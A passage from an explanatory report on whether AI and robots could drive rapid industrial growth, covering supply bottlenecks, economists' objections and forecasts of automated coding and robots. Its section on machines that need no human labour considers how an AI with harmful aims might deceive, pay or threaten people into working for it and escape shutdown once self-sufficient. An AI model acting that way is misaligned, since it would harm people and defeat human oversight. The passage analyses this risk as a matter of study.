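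Each robot also needs actuators, the units of motors and gears that move its joints. At 30 per robot, building five million robots a year would require 150 million actuators, many of them with magnets made from rare-earth metals. A shortage of one such part could delay production of the whole robot. Binder's tables are poorly suited to finding these shortages because they combine thousands of products into broad industries. He acknowledges that his analysis could miss a chip shortage for this reason, and it could miss a magnet shortage too.

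Chips are the most disputed input. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer with more than three years' experience with AI in chip factories, considers an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer guesses that it would raise annual growth in the output of advanced chips from 14% to only 17% or 18%, which would cut the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. According to the post, a leading factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build.

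In reply to a similar objection under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder says that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories at once. The two positions are partly compatible, because the engineer's AI works only at a computer, while Binder assumes robots that can also build and run the factories. But money for more chip factories doesn't help if only a few companies can make the machines inside them. The commenter who raised the objection thought chips could plausibly become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Another commenter suggested that the most advanced chipmaking equipment might be hard to multiply quickly, while output of less advanced chips could grow much more easily.

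The number of chips the robots would need is also very uncertain. Binder assumes each robot needs as much computing power as a human brain, estimates of which span a factor of 10,000. At his central value, running 20 million robots around the clock would take about 5.3 million of today's AI chips. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing power, the robots would need more than 500 million chips.

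The difference is just as large for electricity. At about one kilowatt each, 20 million robots would use 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Their chips would use another 8 gigawatts at the central value, but 800 gigawatts at 100 times that value. An industrial explosion therefore depends on AI being efficient as well as capable. Binder expects the cost of running a model of a given ability to keep falling quickly.

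### Economists' objections

Economists have studied the same possibility with models of the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could speed up world growth about tenfold. It gives three reasons why AI might. First, an AI workforce can expand along with factories and machines, so doubling every input could more than double output. Second, that workforce could grow very quickly. Third, automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output. The paper also assesses nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the time that automation takes.

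Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates some of these limits. Spending on computing makes AI more capable, which lets it automate more tasks. The extra output pays for more computing and other equipment. In the model, investing quickly costs more than investing slowly, so the economy can't jump straight to full automation. GATE is therefore better suited than Binder's tables to studying how automation might spread, but it gives much less detail on which physical industries would have to grow.

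Jones and Tonetti use US history to support their argument about weak links. They argue that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Capital's productivity in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. At three points a year, capital's productivity relative to labour's takes about 23 years to double.

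Binder answers that rapid growth needs only more machines, not better ones. People who lose other jobs could also do the tasks that robots can't. This is a good reply if the remaining work is easy to learn, such as plugging in cables with an AI's guidance, but it is weaker if the work takes years of training, such as repairing turbines.

Demand could also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth at the same pace would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or building machines for their own sake, which is possible but not economically inevitable.

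People may also choose not to automate. Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but thinks competition would defeat any lasting ban, because "someone would say yes" and would soon have far more industry than a rival that refused. Even saving less would leave a country behind. In Part 1's example, two equal countries can each grow at 80% a year if they save everything. If one does and the other saves only half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years.

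He also calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable for forecasting the date but not for politics, because by his own figures a two-year lead means four times the production. A few years could determine which country dominates, or give governments time to agree on limits.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. A reader who reposted it objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. The objection seems fair, because the tables are strong evidence against the view that mines and factories could never expand so quickly, but not evidence that robots will be able to do all the work.

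### Machines that need no human labour

AI systems currently depend on people to replace broken servers, maintain power stations and make new chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in AI software and chip design from the production of chips. It predicts that AI and robots will automate chip production last, because the work is physical and has the longest delays.

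To do without people entirely, AI systems would have to manage several increasingly difficult jobs:

1. run the data centres and power stations, and replace failed parts from stock;
2. make new parts, including chips, motors and cooling equipment;
3. build and repair the factories that make those parts;
4. mine and refine the materials, and transport everything between sites.

An AI system that could only use computers and write code would slowly lose the hardware it runs on. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year after the spares ran out, it would lose half of them in about six and a half years. It could last longer by shutting down less important work, but it couldn't grow.

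Under the doubling-time formula, machines are independent if they can, without human labour, make every essential part at least as fast as it wears out. Making 60 new robots for every 10 that wear out is not enough if they can't make the seals for the pumps that cool the chips.

Rapid growth can begin well before that point. Production could grow many times over while people still did a few percent of the tasks, but the machines would stop without those people. The remaining human tasks might therefore matter little to economic growth at first, but a great deal to whether people can still shut the system down.

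The threshold matters for control partly because people can withhold their labour while AI systems still need it. An AI with harmful aims would then have a practical reason to keep people alive and cooperative, but that reason disappears once the machines can maintain themselves. Forethought warns that faster industrial growth could bring forward an AI takeover, because many routes to one involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about his scenario *AI 2027*, describes physical infrastructure as the main limit on AI's influence once it matches people at work that can be done inside data centres.

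However, AI systems might not have to wait for full independence. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the remaining work. The first stage of the industrial explosion would make this easier, since millions of workers would already be taking instructions from AI, and few of them would see the whole project. Independent machines would not automatically escape control, either. Their owners might still be able to cut the power or withhold materials if they kept those controls out of the machines' reach.

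The same threshold could change how governments treat their citizens. Binder thinks rulers' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them accountable. A government with automated factories and weapons would need neither, much like one that lives on oil money. In their 2026 conversation, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might be able to build robots faster, and could win the industrial race even after losing the race to human-level AI.

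## When do forecasters expect each step?

The best-documented forecasts put automated coding between 2028 and 2030, and cheap general-purpose robots around the end of the decade. Forecasts of largely automated industry are rarer and tend to be vague or conditional. The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define similar-sounding milestones differently.

### Automated coding

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and Eli Lifland moved his from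 early 2032 to mid-2030. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an automated coder will exist. Both had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain over unaided work grows exponentially:

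months left = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

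The result depends much more on the doubling time than on today's speed-up. The date moves five months later if programmers are only 1.5 times as fast, but 21 months later if the gain takes ten months to double. The evidence for the doubling time is thin and comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic staff, which gave a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times about seven months later. The first survey sampled heavy users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo allows for some of this by assuming slower growth than the surveys imply.

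The group also extrapolates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but say they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

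Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought that was too confident. One of his worries is that poor judgement or misaligned goals could keep AI from replacing programmers even after its technical skills are good enough.

All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A reader who accepts Halstead's 60% but thinks there is a 25% chance that regulation or a voluntary pause would delay the milestone past January 2030 would put the overall chance at 45%.

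### Automated research

The next milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including law and medicine as well as AI research. In April, the forecasters moved their median dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier.

Even members of the group disagree about how soon it would follow an automated coder. Halstead allows a 25% chance that some research steps must happen one after another, which would make the gap at least six months. Lifland expects a shorter gap than the model predicts, mainly because AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead also cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers,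 so they may overstate its judgement on open questions.

Other researchers expect a much longer wait. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil said that AI able to do literally everything remote workers do was about 30 years away. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed with him, said he would take about five years or 20% off Erdil's forecasts. Their milestone is broader than automated AI research, and their forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026.

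### General-purpose robots

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". This is too vague to check. Factory robots met the description decades ago, and GPT-6 Astra met it in 2026 by using physical robot arms to stand bottles upright. Because Altman wrote "may", the forecast would not be wrong even if nothing new arrived in 2027.

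Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has more precise questions. One of them, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that such a robot would be available before 2030, up from about 42% in October 2025 as robots improved. But a robot could probably meet those conditions and still work too slowly to be cheaper than a person, as the earlier cost example showed.

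Brooks expects a longer wait for dexterous robot hands. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) keeps his original forecast that they will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He also predicted that a robot that can get around almost any US home would go on sale no earlier than 2030, and at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. He now thinks even those dates may be too early, because nobody has demonstrated such a robot in a laboratory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he accepts that it may improve markedly.

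### Largely automated industry

Altman writes that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". He imagines people making the first million humanoids, which then run the whole supply chain, from mining to factories, and build more robots. He gives no date, and Forethought doesn't date its three phases of industrial growth either.

The closest thing to a dated forecast is a conditional estimate of robot production. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 if robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027.

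Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers currently make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if humanoid makers buy all of them. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, so their forecast could be too low if such robots become useful before 2030.

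Even three million robots a year wouldn't automate industry quickly, because building a billion at that rate would take more than 300 years. Production would have to keep growing rapidly well after 2030, so the timeline depends heavily on the growth rates estimated by Forethought and Binder.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

Some definitions of "general AI" require physical skills, and others don't. The AI Futures Project's expert-level AI needs only cognitive skills. The system in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) must also be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari by controlling a robot. It must also pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, according to a copy of the Metaculus criteria.

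The robot requirement doesn't necessarily make the Metaculus date later. An AI could assemble the car and fool the judges without matching the world's best scientists, or outperform those scientists and still fail to fit the car's smallest parts. So a gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure how long robotics will lag behind research.

| Milestone | Forecast | Source and date made | Physical skill required? | Condition |
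|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | No | Not clearly stated |
| Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | AI Futures Project, August 2026 | No | No slowdown for non-technical reasons |
| AI that can do all remote work | About 30 years away | Erdil, 2025 | No | None stated |
| General AI | Median of October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 | Yes | None |
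| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | 74% before 2030 | Metaculus, July 2026 | Yes | None |
| Tesla robots on sale to US consumers | Median of May 2029 | Metaculus, October 2025 | Yes | None |
| Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | Brooks, 2018 | Yes | None |
| 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year | By the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière, April 2026 | Yes | Demand surges at the end of 2027 |

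The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August 2025, when the Metaculus median for general AI was July 2032, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Forecasts can move later, too. In October 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets an easier standard, was October 2026. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028.

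### Which step comes first?

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to automate their own programming and research first, which could then speed up robotics and manufacturing. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, and most of its economic value to come from those jobs even afterwards. They estimate that research and development has produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. The economy also spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work offers much larger savings.

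They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would let AI do only six of 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists. The others included preparing tissue samples and using laboratory instruments. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too.

The argument about economic value is convincing, but it doesn't settle what will be automated first. An AI company might automate its own research first to gain an advantage over competitors, even if automating office work would eventually be worth far more. The medical example also applies less well to AI research, because AI experiments run on computers.

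Their stronger objection is that experiments need computing power. They calculate that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency rose tenfold if extra AI researchers can replace scarce computing power only as well as capital can replace labour in US manufacturing.

General models could also learn to control robots before anyone automates research. This has partly happened. Astra, though slow and imprecise, outscored specialised policies on RoboDojo while people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Early robot skill is compatible with either of the other views, since both allow robots to improve before AI has automated research.

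| View | What should happen first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research first | AI progress speeds up sharply while most workplaces change little, and robotics advances soon afterwards | Agents do nearly all the programming, but models improve no faster |
| Broad automation first | AI replaces workers in many ordinary occupations while researchers still do essential work | AI runs whole research programmes while most ordinary jobs remain hard to automate |
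| Robot skills before automated research | Successive general models handle new robot tasks better while people still direct research | Robot skills stall until AI takes over research |

Total revenue is a poor way to tell these views apart. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project treats rising revenue as a sign that automated coding is getting closer, but Erdil and Barnett also expect AI companies to earn large sums before research is automated. The split between revenue from programmers and revenue from other jobs, such as bookkeeping or customer service, would be more informative.

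Erdil and Barnett also predict that the public will notice waves of job losses well before AI transforms the economy. The AI Futures Project tracks public attention to AI with a survey, which showed no increase by August 2026. The group suspects the survey is a poor measure, so the result is only weak evidence that broad automation had not yet begun.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Tesla's promises have been far too optimistic. It planned to make 10,000 humanoids in 2025 but failed to deliver them. That number would have been more than 60% of the world output that Denain and Rivière estimate for that year. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Tesla was still promising products "at a scale that we have yet to see". If Tesla's robots use as many precision reducers as a typical humanoid, its proposed line for a million robots a year would need about twice as many reducers as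 suppliers now make for all purposes.

Outside forecasters have been more cautious. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) showed a 33% chance that Tesla would mass-produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027. A year later the figure was 18%. Metaculus counts only robots that work autonomously, not remotely controlled ones.

The chief executive of another humanoid company claimed that such robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière think world production of up to three million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Even at that upper rate, making 13 million would take more than four years.

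Brooks has a better record. In 2018 he predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, or carry a parcel from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028. He declared both forecasts correct in mid-2026 because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either kind of robot. He considers his 2018 forecasts slightly too optimistic overall. But many of them give only an earliest date, so they count as correct however late the technology arrives. Those correct forecasts are better evidence that companies promised too much than that Brooks can predict when a robot will appear.

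At least one of Brooks's forecasts looks too cautious. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already offers roughly that. Brooks still treats the forecast as open, because people help the cars remotely and he had meant cars that need no such help. But he agreed to count Waymo-style services towards another forecast, about driverless taxis in 50 cities. By that looser standard, his first forecast was wrong by at least six years. Holson was also too cautious, because robots completed most of his chores within about three months.

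Recent forecasts about digital work have erred in both directions. *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) predicted in mid-January how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already looked clearly too low. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By August 2026, the group judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

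In these few cases, forecasters more often underestimated what a robot could do once than how many useful robots companies would sell. The $20,000 robot in the Metaculus question requires both technical progress and a commercial product, so neither kind of error reliably indicates whether the 74% forecast is too high.
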